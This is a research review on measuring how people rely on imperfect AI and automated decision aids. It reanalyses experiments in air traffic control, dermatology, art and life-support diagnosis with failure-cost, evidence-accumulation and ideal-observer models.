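In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed public data from experiments that recorded first and final answers. In two of these experiments, each participant made 24 judgments and received wrong advice on five. One used an art task with non-experts, and the other a dermatology task with professionals who averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field.

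| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| First answers right, before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Final answers right, after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Failure cost | 17.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Relative self-reliance | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Relative AI reliance | 30.6% | 10.0% |

If G is zero, the formula for the failure cost gives about 17.1 and 7.6 points, close to the observed 17.2 and 7.1 (own calculation). Nearly all of the loss therefore came from people giving up right answers, and hardly anyone switched from a wrong answer to a right one after bad advice.

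The two groups started from almost the same accuracy, so a difference in starting accuracy does not explain why the art participants lost more. Expertise might explain the difference, but so might the task or how convincing the wrong advice was. The dermatology participants also took up correct advice much less often, which suggests they changed their answers less in general.

In the art task, people who lost less accuracy to wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 trials with correct advice (correlation −0.61). Strickland and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern.

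Each participant saw only five trials on which the AI was wrong, so these data are better suited to group averages than to individual scores. The average participant was right at first on only two or three of those trials, so one changed answer could lower their relative self-reliance by a third or a half (own calculation). Participants who got all five wrong at first have no relative self-reliance score.

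In the trip-planning experiment, 258 people worked on tasks of three levels of complexity, each with two types of uncertainty. Final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across the six combinations, with a clear effect of complexity (p < .001). These final accuracy figures alone don't show that wrong advice does more damage on complex tasks.

Most of the variation in final accuracy was already present in people's first answers. When Liu adjusted for accuracy before the advice, the effect of complexity shrank and was no longer significant (p = .119). Average accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7% after people saw the wrong advice. Complexity may still have a modest effect, but looking only at final accuracy made it seem much larger than these data support.

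Liu also used people's unaided first answers to check whether harder items could explain a drop in accuracy. In a chess experiment with 100 people, an AI system's advice became much worse after the twentieth of 30 trials for one group and much better for another. In the group whose advice got worse, good final choices fell from 69.6% in the ten trials before the change to 20.8% in the five after it, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. The change in unaided first choices did not differ significantly between the two groups, so harder positions are an unlikely explanation for the drop.

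The fall of almost 49 points reflects both an increase in wrong advice and the loss of much of the correct advice that had been raising the group's accuracy, so it does not measure the effect of wrong advice alone. The system's advice was right on 80% of trials before the change and only 20% afterwards. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would need to compare first and final choices separately for trials with correct and wrong advice.

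## Why the failure cost is not a rate of reliance

Suppose airport officers copy every label from the luggage software without looking at the X-ray image. They are then wrong on every mislabelled bag, so their failure cost equals the accuracy they would have had on those bags without the software. It is 95 percentage points if that accuracy would have been 95%, 72 points if it would have been 72%, and 50 points if they could only have guessed. The failure cost differs across these cases even though the officers rely on the software completely in all of them.

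Officers can also rely on software without any failure cost. If they copied the labels only on bags they would have got wrong anyway, the wrong labels would not lower their accuracy.

Estimating reliance from accuracy therefore requires an account of how people combine the advice with what they see. The air traffic control experiment provides three averages for testing such accounts. Participants were right on 89% of trials without the aid, 94% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice.

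### Three simple accounts of how people use advice

People might copy the aid on a fixed share of trials, c, and judge the aircraft as usual on the rest. Their accuracy would then be:

Accuracy with correct advice = c + (1 − c) × 0.89

Accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − c) × 0.89

Participants' 94% accuracy with correct advice implies that they copied the aid on 45% of trials, but their 73% accuracy with wrong advice implies that they copied it on only 18% (own calculations from the published averages). They did not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so the two shares should match if everyone copied at the same rate without looking at the aircraft. The difference suggests that what participants saw affected whether they accepted the advice.

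Alternatively, people may either know the answer or guess, and follow the aid only when they would otherwise guess. Half of all guesses between two answers are right, so an unaided accuracy of 89% means people know the answer on 78% of trials and guess on 22%. Even if they followed the aid every time they would have guessed, they would still be right on 78% of failure trials (own calculation). They were right on 73%, so wrong advice must also have led them to give up some correct answers that were more than guesses.

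That 5-point gap is not large, and if true unaided accuracy were 88%, the minimum would fall to 76%. But people also lost about three times as much from wrong advice as they gained from correct advice. The account implies that the loss and the gain should be equal, because a guess is as likely to be right as wrong. People who are unsure but still right three times in four have more to lose from wrong advice than people who are guessing.

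A third account allows for such partial knowledge. On each trial, the aircraft give a person some amount of evidence for the right answer, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The person is right whenever the evidence is above zero. Advice shifts the evidence by a constant amount towards the recommended answer. If z(p) is the average amount of evidence that makes a person right on a share p of trials, the shifts are (own calculations from the published averages):

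Shift from correct advice = z(0.94) − z(0.89) = 1.555 − 1.227 = 0.33

Shift from wrong advice = z(0.89) − z(0.73) = 1.227 − 0.613 = 0.61

On this scale, wrong advice moved people almost twice as far as correct advice did, so a single constant shift does not fit the averages. The estimate for correct advice is imprecise because accuracy is close to its ceiling. Strickland and colleagues report a standard error of 2 percentage points for the 94%, and moving it that far up or down would put the shift anywhere from 0.18 to 0.52 (own calculation).

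The accounts are easier to compare if each one first has to match the 94% accuracy with correct advice (own calculations):

| How people use the aid | Expected accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| They copy it on 45% of all trials | 49% |
| They follow it on 45% of the trials on which they would guess | 84% |
| It shifts their evidence by 0.33 | 82% |
| Observed accuracy | 73% |

Wrong advice would have lowered accuracy far more than it did if people had copied it, and less than it did under the other two accounts. A mixture of copying and guessing could match the 73% exactly, but the match would be weak evidence for that mixture, because almost any account with two adjustable quantities can match two averages.

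### What group averages can hide

All these calculations treat the 24 participants as identical. Suppose instead that 18 of them are right on 95% of pairs without help and copy the aid on 6% of trials, while the other six are right on 71% and copy it on 66%. This group would average 89% without the aid, 94% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice, the same as in the experiment (own calculation with invented individuals). So each participant could have copied at a fixed rate, even though the averages seemed to rule that out.

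A constant shift can match the averages too. Suppose everyone is right on 89% of pairs without the aid, half the participants ignore the aid, and the advice shifts the other half's evidence by 1.05. The averages are again 94% and 73% (own calculation).

The account in which people either know the answer or guess is harder to defend by appealing to a mixture of people. Its minimum accuracy applies to each person, so it also applies to the average of any mixture.

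Individual results could distinguish the two invented groups. In the first, six people would be right on only 24% of failure trials. In the second, advice would not affect twelve people, and another twelve would be right on 57% of failure trials. The correlation between people's gains and losses would be strongly positive in both groups, so it could not distinguish them.

### How many answers wrong advice changed

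The failure cost of 16 points is a net figure:

Failure cost = share of answers that wrong advice turned wrong − share that it turned right

Wrong advice can change someone's answer from wrong to right if the larger penalty for accepting wrong advice makes them check a recommendation they would otherwise have agreed with.

Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered the same trial both with and without the aid, but the averages set limits. Participants were wrong on 27% of failure trials, so wrong advice cannot have turned more than 27% of answers wrong. It must have turned at least 16% wrong to produce the net loss. The possible shares of all failure trials are (own calculations from the published averages):

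| Answer without the aid | Answer with wrong advice | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62% | 73% |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | 27% |
| Wrong | Right | 0% | 11% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 11% |

If wrong advice never corrected an answer, it changed 16% of answers from right to wrong. At the other extreme, it corrected every error people would have made alone and caused every error they made with the aid. The second case is very implausible, but it is consistent with the averages.

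The benefit of correct advice is also a net figure. It changed between 5% and 11% of answers from wrong to right, and between 0% and 6% from right to wrong (own calculation).

Comparing each failure trial with its manual counterpart would not show how often participants relied on the advice, because people are inconsistent. If unaided errors fell at random, two unaided answers to the same pair of aircraft would differ about 20% of the time (own calculation). A researcher who counted every pair that a participant judged correctly alone and wrongly with the aid would attribute some of this inconsistency to the advice.

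Even an exact count of changed answers would not be a rate of reliance, because advice can influence how people reach an answer without changing it. For example, participants who overruled wrong advice took almost half a second longer than usual.

### Two running totals

Strickland and colleagues used response times as well as accuracy to estimate how advice entered people's decisions. They fitted an evidence accumulation model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for an answer. Their version, the linear ballistic accumulator, comes from Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*. In the aircraft task, it works as follows:

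1. "Conflict" and "non-conflict" each have a running total of evidence. Each total starts a trial at a random point between zero and an upper limit.
2. Both totals rise in a straight line. The rate of each total varies from trial to trial around an average, which is normally higher for the right answer.
3. Each answer has a threshold, the amount of evidence it requires. The person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first.
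4. The response time is the time that the winning total took, plus some time for taking in the display and pressing the key.

For each total:

Time to threshold = (threshold − starting point) / rate

People make errors when the total for the wrong answer happens to start high or rise quickly. With higher thresholds, they answer more slowly but more accurately, because a high start matters less when the total has further to rise.

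Advice can change the rates in two ways. Excitation speeds up the total for the recommended answer, and inhibition slows down the total for the other answer:

Rate for the recommended answer = rate without the aid + excitation

Rate for the other answer = rate without the aid − inhibition

Suppose two aircraft are in conflict and the aid wrongly recommends "NON-CONF". In this invented example, the "conflict" and "non-conflict" totals each have a threshold of 2. The "conflict" total starts at 0.4 and rises by 1.0 per second without the aid, while the "non-conflict" total starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.6 per second. Taking in the display and pressing the key add 0.3 seconds.

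| | "Conflict" reaches its threshold after | "Non-conflict" reaches its threshold after | Answer | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | Right | 1.9 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition of 0.3 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | Right | 2.6 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation of 0.3 | 1.6 s | 2.0 s | Right | 1.9 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition of 0.6 | 4.0 s | 3.0 s | Wrong | 3.3 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation of 0.6 | 1.6 s | 1.5 s | Wrong | 1.8 s |

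Strong inhibition and strong excitation cause the same error, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Response time can, because the error is slow with inhibition and fast with excitation. Weaker inhibition delays the answer but leaves it correct, while weaker excitation changes neither the answer nor the response time.

The distinction matters for reliance because enough excitation could bring the total for the recommended answer to its threshold even if the person never looked at the aircraft. Inhibition only slows the other total, so the person still needs some evidence from the aircraft to reach an answer.

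### Inhibition and direct use of the advice

To estimate excitation and inhibition, Strickland and colleagues compared rates on aided trials with rates on matched manual trials. They found both effects, but inhibition was much larger. Depending on trial type, estimated inhibition was about 10 to 13 times its uncertainty (standard deviation), compared with 2 to 3 times for excitation. In simulations with the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the accuracy gained from correct advice and most of the accuracy and time lost to wrong advice.

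Inhibition also explains why correct advice made people more accurate but no faster. It makes the total for the wrong answer rise more slowly, so people choose the right answer more often, but the total for the right answer rises no faster than it does without the aid.

People with stronger inhibition tended to gain more accuracy from the aid, while those with stronger excitation tended to lose more when it was wrong. These links are tentative because the study had 24 participants. If they hold, two people who benefit equally from correct advice may use the aid differently and face different risks when it is wrong.

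Strickland and colleagues suggest that inhibition lets people use advice without leaving the decision to the aid. But inhibition caused most of the damage from wrong advice in their simulations, so people lost accuracy while still using evidence from the aircraft.

*Automated decision aids* found that participants treated a 75% reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of a 95% reliable aid. It interprets this difference as participants giving the more reliable aid more autonomous influence over their decisions.

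In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) summarise these experiments as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable. The 90% aid in the first experiment was about as accurate as its users.

The same tutorial reanalyses an experiment in which participants judged aircraft pairs as before, but in some blocks also had to press a different key when they saw certain callsigns. Excitation from the advice was smaller in the blocks with this second task. This would be a sensible adjustment, because a quick answer based on the advice could come before the person noticed the callsign.

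The results without the second task were less clear than in the first experiment. One statistical test favoured inhibition, but on another the data were about equally likely with and without it, and the evidence for excitation was weak. A model with neither effect fitted the whole experiment much worse, so the advice clearly influenced the decisions, though it is less certain how.

Many experiments have too few trials for this kind of modelling. For these, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern that accompanied inhibition in their first experiment: correct advice raises accuracy, while wrong advice lowers it and slows people down. But *Automated decision aids* found this pattern overall in an experiment where people also drew directly on the more reliable aid's advice. The pattern may therefore indicate inhibition, but it does not rule out excitation.

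### Copying on some trials

In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) reached a different conclusion about how people use advice. Participants judged lengths under time pressure with a reliable but imperfect aid. Their response times suggested that they used only one source of information on each trial, and their answers suggested that this was sometimes the aid and sometimes the lines themselves. This resembles copying the aid on some trials without ever combining its advice with the evidence from the lines.

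Copying could also reproduce the average times in the aircraft experiment. Suppose participants always read the advice first, which takes 0.46 seconds. On 21% of trials they then copy it, answering after about 0.7 seconds in total, and on the rest they judge the aircraft as usual. If they copy mostly on harder pairs, of which they would get 76% right alone, average accuracy is 94% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice. Correct answers take on average 2.08 seconds with correct advice and 2.48 seconds with wrong advice, as in the experiment (own calculations, ignoring any difference in time between easy and hard pairs).

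If people used this strategy, about a fifth of aided answers would cluster at around 0.7 seconds in the full distribution of times. Strickland and colleagues' model has no such cluster, yet it closely fitted the fast, middle and slow parts of the distribution. Such copying is therefore unlikely in the aircraft task, although fitting both models to the same data would be a stronger test. People may also use advice differently when comparing lengths than when judging moving aircraft.

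In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) explain more generally why averages can mislead. One person may be slow and accurate because they demand a lot of evidence, and another because they process evidence well but are slow to press the key. The two could have the same average response time and error rate, but the spread and shape of their response times would differ.

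### What the model assumes

The conclusions about excitation and inhibition depend on the assumptions that the two totals rise independently, at rates that stay constant within a trial, and that the aircraft and the advice both contribute from the start, with effects on the rates that add together. These assumptions would not hold for someone who looked at the aircraft for a second, then read the advice and looked again.

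Strickland and colleagues also assumed that each participant's non-decision time (the time for taking in the display and pressing the key) was the same with and without the aid. If reading the advice delayed the start of a decision, that delay would appear in the model as a change in rates or thresholds. But reading time alone cannot explain the main result, because correct answers took much longer with wrong advice and hardly any longer with correct advice.

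Researchers have mostly used such models for decisions that take less than about 1.5 seconds, but people in the aircraft experiment took about two. Longer decisions may involve several stages instead of one continuous build-up of evidence. Boag and colleagues report simulations of multi-stage decisions, averaging up to 7.4 seconds, in which standard models still fitted well and gave sensible estimates. This supports using the models for longer decisions, but it also means that a good fit does not prove that people decide in one stage.

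A reviewer of the aircraft experiment proposed, as another explanation, that people might read the advice before they look at the aircraft and so give the recommended answer a head start. In the model, this is equivalent to a lower threshold for that answer. A head start adds the same amount of evidence however long the decision takes, while a change in rate adds more as time passes. A head start would therefore produce a larger share of its extra errors among fast answers than a change in rate would.

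Strickland and colleagues tested a version of the model in which thresholds could change with the recommendation, and found no support for it. Thresholds also differed little with and without the aid. In the second session they were slightly higher without it, but simulations suggested that this difference hardly affected performance.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) found that thresholds mattered more. Participants saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was fractured, and pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. They needed less evidence to agree than to disagree. They also seemed to need slightly more evidence before answering when the advice supposedly came from an AI system rather than from people.

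In the first of the two experiments, the 46 participants answered 90 milliseconds faster when the advice supposedly came from other participants, but agreed with it no more often. Agreement rates alone would not have revealed this difference. The threshold difference was small, and less consistent in the second experiment, where the human advisers were supposedly radiologists.

The response keys may explain why the two tasks gave different results. Someone with an "agree" key can lean towards agreeing before the trial begins. In the aircraft task the keys meant "conflict" and "non-conflict", so participants could not favour the recommended answer until they had read the recommendation. The timing of the advice may matter too. Boag and colleagues describe a medical image task in which people received a diagnostic cue that was right 65% of the time and shifted their bias towards the cued answer.

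### Checking without noticing

Evidence accumulation models estimate how strongly the available information affects an answer, but not whether someone failed to look at it or looked and missed what it meant. Manzey and colleagues could investigate which had happened in their simulated life-support system. Students had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the computer recorded which readings each student opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis.

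Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error, and the other seven had checked too little. In earlier experiments with this simulation, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly.

Once the readings were open, the students who noticed the error spent longer on each one than they had when the aid was right, which suggests that they had seen a contradiction. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. In Bowden, Long and Loft's air traffic control experiment, the delay also came after people had started checking.

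A second experiment tested whether people had taken in what they looked at. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and the student had to report what the readings had shown. Of 88 students, 11 followed the diagnosis:

| What happened | Students |
|---|---|
| They did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| They opened them but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
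| They knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway | 1 |

Manzey and colleagues compare the four students who looked without registering the contradiction to people who miss something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

Memory might account for some of this difference. Three of the four students reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. They may have misread the display, or read it correctly and then remembered it in line with the diagnosis they had just accepted. Recording eye movements would not settle which happened, because it would only confirm that they had looked.

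The records of what students opened are also not enough to count how many the aid misled, because a student without an aid can misread a display too. In the first experiment's manual group, one of the 14 students got the critical fault wrong. The second experiment had no manual group for comparison, so its 11 errors cannot be used to calculate a failure cost.

Checking, following the aid and trusting it did not always go together. In the first experiment, students whose aid carried out the repairs checked less thoroughly on the most complex faults than the other students, but they were no more likely to follow its wrong diagnosis.

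In the second experiment, some students saw the aid fail at the start of a long session. Their trust fell and then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail. A trust questionnaire near the end of the session would have missed much of this lasting effect on behaviour.

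### What to record alongside accuracy

In their review, Raees and Papangelis argue that final accuracy, agreement with the aid and changes of answer cannot on their own show whether people relied on an AI system appropriately. They stress recording what the person would have decided before seeing the advice. Researchers could then replace the ranges in the table of possible changes with counts, at least for people who answer before they see the advice.

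The count would still depend on which errors a researcher attributes to reliance. In the aircraft experiment, counting every acceptance of wrong advice would give 27% of failure trials, while counting only right answers given up, as Schemmer and colleagues do, would give between 16% and 27% (own calculations). Reporting each combination of first answer, advice and final answer would let readers count either way.

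For aids that show their advice immediately, researchers should report both the group averages and each person's accuracy with and without the aid. Readers can't tell from the averages alone whether everyone used the advice a little or a few people copied most of it.

Raees and Papangelis also recommend measuring people's expertise and confidence in the task, and considering its difficulty. Confidence ratings could help separate guesses from firmer judgements. In the account in which people know or guess, that difference could only be inferred from accuracy. Eight of the 22 studies in the review asked people how confident they were. Twenty used participants without expertise in the task or in AI, so their results may not apply to professionals.

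Most of the studies also treat reliance as fixed, although people may change how they use an aid as they learn when it fails. Researchers could look for such changes if they recorded the order of trials, with the advice and answer on each. The review also found that many studies try to make people engage more with the advice but barely measure whether they do.

Response times and records of which information people open can help fill that gap. In the aircraft experiment, both aircraft were visible throughout, so the person's answer and its timing were the only evidence of how the advice had affected the decision. In the life-support simulation, students had to open each reading, so the computer could also record what they checked and how long they spent on it.

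## When a failure cost is compatible with good use of the aid

An aid can cause an error even though the person was right to follow its advice. Suppose airport officers working alone would be right on 60% of a set of very murky bags, while the luggage software is right on 99% of them. Officers who copy every label make one error per 100 bags instead of 40. They might have got that one bag right without the software, so it may well have caused the error, but giving its labels less weight would have led to many more errors.

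A failure cost therefore does not show that people gave the advice too much weight, because they had to decide before they knew it was wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging whether people rely on an AI system appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the system can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise.

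Fok and Weld prefer the second. Two identical loan applications might get the same advice from the system, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is graded by outcome, a clerk who follows the advice both times relies on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the clerk had no way to tell the two cases apart. They also ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly.

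People might use a simple strategy of following a system because of its overall record, or a more detailed one based on learning where it tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who leave the camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow.

### Gains and losses over many decisions

One test of a strategy is whether it improves accuracy over many decisions, including those on which the aid fails:

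Net effect = reliability × correct-advice benefit − (1 − reliability) × failure cost

In Strickland and colleagues' air traffic control experiment, correct advice prevented about 4.5 errors per 100 decisions, and wrong advice added about 1.6. Overall, the aid raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.9, own calculation from the published averages).

The break-even reliability of about 76% given earlier, 16/(5 + 16), assumes that the benefit and the failure cost stay fixed. But people who know that an aid is often wrong have reason to give its advice less weight, as participants did with the 75% reliable aid in *Automated decision aids*. An aid less than 76% reliable could therefore still help if people used it cautiously enough.

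In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) estimated the break-even point at 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%), using 12 studies that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. They wanted a standard for Conflict Probe, a program that warns US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

Whether Conflict Probe met the standard depended on how they counted its correct answers. Its reliability was above the whole interval when they credited it for a large set of aircraft pairs that it had rightly left unflagged, and below the whole interval when they didn't. Most pairs of aircraft are nowhere near each other, so a controller learns little when Conflict Probe leaves them unflagged.

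### An ideal user of the air traffic control aid

A positive net effect doesn't show that people used the aid as well as they could have. To judge that, we need to know how accurate an ideal user would be with correct advice and with wrong advice. We can calculate this with a standard signal detection model, which resembles the account in which advice shifts a person's evidence. The calculations throughout are our own, based on the published accuracy, reliability and payoffs.

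1. On each trial, the aircraft give the user some amount of evidence, x, for the answer that the aid recommends. A negative x is evidence against it. The amount varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose average is +1.23 if the advice is right and −1.23 if it is wrong. A user who ignored the aid and went by the sign of x would be right on 89% of trials, like the participants in the manual condition.
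2. With these two curves, the aircraft alone make the recommended answer e^(2.45x) times as likely as the other one.
3. An aid with 90% reliability is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. If its errors are independent of the user's, the combined odds that the recommendation is right are 9 × e^(2.45x).
4. To be right as often as possible, the user should accept the advice whenever these odds are above 1. This means whenever x is above −ln(9)/2.45, or −0.90.

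The user therefore overrules the aid only when the aircraft provide fairly strong evidence against it. If Φ(a) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a, the user's accuracy is:

Accuracy with correct advice = Φ(1.23 + 0.90) = 98%

Accuracy with wrong advice = Φ(1.23 − 0.90) = 63%

The ideal user's failure cost is 26 points, compared with 16 for the participants. By this standard, the participants gave the advice too little weight.

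But the experiment penalized accepting wrong advice so heavily that accepting a recommendation raised the expected bonus only if its odds of being right were better than 5 to 1. A user who wants the largest bonus should therefore accept the advice only when x is above −ln(9/5)/2.45, or −0.24. That user would be accurate on Φ(1.23 + 0.24) = 93% of trials with correct advice and Φ(1.23 − 0.24) = 84% of trials with wrong advice. The failure cost is now only 5 points, and by this standard the participants gave the advice too much weight.

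| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | All trials | Bonus per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 89% | 89% | 89% | $3.46 |
| Ideal user, largest bonus | 93% | 84% | 92% | $3.55 |
| Participants | 94% | 73% | 92% | $3.11 |
| Ideal user, highest accuracy | 98% | 63% | 95% | $3.00 |
| Follows all advice | 100% | 0% | 90% | $0.00 |

Participants would have earned more by ignoring the aid, although using it made them more accurate. With these payoffs, even the best possible use of the aid would have added only about 9 cents per block. The bonuses are in Australian dollars and assume no missed trials.

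This evidence does not justify calling the participants careless, because Strickland and colleagues did not tell them the exact weights or that the aid was right 90% of the time. Compared with a right answer, participants lost 10 units for accepting wrong advice and 2 for rejecting correct advice, a ratio of 5. An ideal user would match their 73% accuracy with wrong advice if the ratio were about 2, and their 94% accuracy with correct advice if it were about 4. Participants may have known that accepting wrong advice was worse but underestimated how much worse.

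### How the ideal failure cost changes with reliability and skill

If the user is right on 89% of trials alone and wants to be right as often as possible, the same model gives the following results for other aids (own calculations):

| Reliability | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Failure cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 86% | 3 points | +0.3 points |
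| 75% | 95% | 78% | 11 points | +2 points |
| 90% | 98% | 63% | 26 points | +6 points |
| 95% | 99% | 51% | 38 points | +8 points |
| 99% | 99.9% | 26% | 63 points | +10 points |

The failure cost rises with reliability because people should give more weight to a better aid. An employer who replaces a 75% reliable aid with a 99% reliable one may find that staff are misled far more often when the new aid fails. That could happen even if they use both aids perfectly, so it doesn't show that they have become complacent.

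An ideal user still benefits slightly from the 60% reliable aid, so the 76% break-even point doesn't apply to them. An aid that is right half the time does no harm because the user ignores it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves more generally that access to an AI system can't make such a user less accurate on average, although the gain shrinks when the system's information overlaps with what the user already knows. In the air traffic control experiment, the failures fell on random trials, so it is reasonable to assume that the aid's errors were independent of the user's. That would be a poor assumption for an AI system that tends to make errors on the items its users find hard.

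An ideal user's gains and losses also depend on their skill. With the 90% reliable aid, an ideal user who is right on 80% of pairs alone gains 18 points of accuracy when the advice is correct and loses 48 when it is wrong. One who is right on 98% alone gains about 2 and loses about 4 (own calculations). The correlation between people's gains and losses is therefore not a sign that they use the aid poorly.

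The model leaves out effort. People can decide how closely to look at the aircraft, and advice may lead them to look less. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a rational user who sees the advice first and then chooses how much more information to gather, when gathering it takes effort. If there are only two possible states, such as conflict and non-conflict, advice never lowers the average quality of this user's decisions, even when it leads the user to check less.

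With three or more possible states, advice can make a rational person's decisions worse on average. In one example, a treatment is very useful for severely ill patients, slightly useful for low-risk patients and harmful for a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop ordering tests, and the doctor's decisions can then be worse on average than they would have been with the tests and no advice. The doctor is still behaving rationally, because skipping the tests saves time and effort. Lower average accuracy with an aid therefore doesn't prove that people made a mistake, if they are free to save effort.

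### People compared with seven strategies

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with ideal and less than ideal strategies. Participants judged whether blue or orange was more common in images of random dots, where the split was close to 52% and 48%. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that they were told was right 93% of the time.

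Three experiments each had 36 people in the analysis. The aid showed a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence in the first and third experiments, but only the colour in the second. Participants scored points only in the third, gaining five for each right answer and losing five for each wrong one.

Bartlett and McCarley used each participant's unaided results to predict how well that person would do with the aid under seven strategies. They measured performance by sensitivity, which is 0 for someone who can't tell the colours apart and was 3 for the aid. The last column shows how far each prediction was above or below what people achieved, averaged over the three experiments:

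| Strategy | How the person uses the aid | Predicted minus actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, with more weight on the better judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Requires less evidence for the recommended colour, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judge the image blue | +0.46 |
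| Best decides | Always follows whichever of the two is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

The ideal user in the aircraft calculation follows the optimal contingent criterion strategy. People fell well short of it. The aid raised their sensitivity by 0.54, which means they judged about 90% of images correctly instead of about 84% (own calculation from the published hit and false alarm rates). The aid alone judged 93% correctly.

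Participants would therefore have done better by copying the aid every time, even though this would have made them wrong on every failure trial. Their failure cost would have been about 84 points, the largest possible. In this task, a researcher who tried to minimise the failure cost would have steered people away from a simple strategy that worked better than their own.

Probability matching came closest to people's overall sensitivity, but they probably did not use it, because they leaned towards the aid's answer much less than that strategy implies. They may have shifted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. In this model, someone who is right on 84% of images without the aid would be right on about 66% of the images the aid gets wrong after the shift people made, and on about 42% after the ideal shift (own calculation).

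A rival explanation fitted the data about equally well. In it, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and these shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across people. Bartlett and McCarley thought people were unlikely to differ that much, and tentatively preferred the first explanation. Under both explanations, people could have gained more from the aid.

People also did no better when the aid showed a number for how strong its evidence was. They could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low, but they seem to have ignored the number. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to save effort.

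### Following advice too often or at the wrong times

People can fall short of an ideal user by following advice too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate these problems and can contradict itself. If people using an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on the system too much.

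Guo and colleagues start from cases in which the person's own answer differs from the system's. Their "reliance level" is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the system's answer. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who chooses between the two answers using all the available information. They then compare four scores:

- the baseline, from always following the person or always following the system, whichever is better
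- the benchmark, from choosing rationally in each case
- the constrained benchmark, from choosing as well as possible while adopting the system's answer exactly as often as the real person did
- the person's actual score.

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from adopting the system's answer too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when the system is the better judge. Measuring both by their effect on the score keeps a wrong reliance level from counting for much when it makes little difference. For instance, if a person and a system are both guessing, any reliance level is as good as any other.

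Strickland and colleagues did not record what participants would have answered without the advice, so the air traffic control averages allow only a rough version of this calculation, based on the share of all recommendations that participants accepted. That share was about 87%. An ideal user would accept 92% to maximize accuracy or 85% to maximize the bonus, so participants relied on the aid too little for the first goal and too much for the second (own calculations).

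For accuracy, the baseline is 90%, the benchmark 94.8%, the constrained benchmark 93.3% and the actual score 91.9%. Participants achieved about 40% of the possible improvement. They missed the rest in roughly equal parts because they accepted too few recommendations and because they accepted the wrong ones. For the bonus, they fell 44 cents per block short of the ideal, about 4 cents from accepting too many recommendations and the other 40 from accepting the wrong ones (own calculations). These splits are imprecise, because the published accuracy with correct advice could easily be off by 2 points and because averages don't show differences between people.

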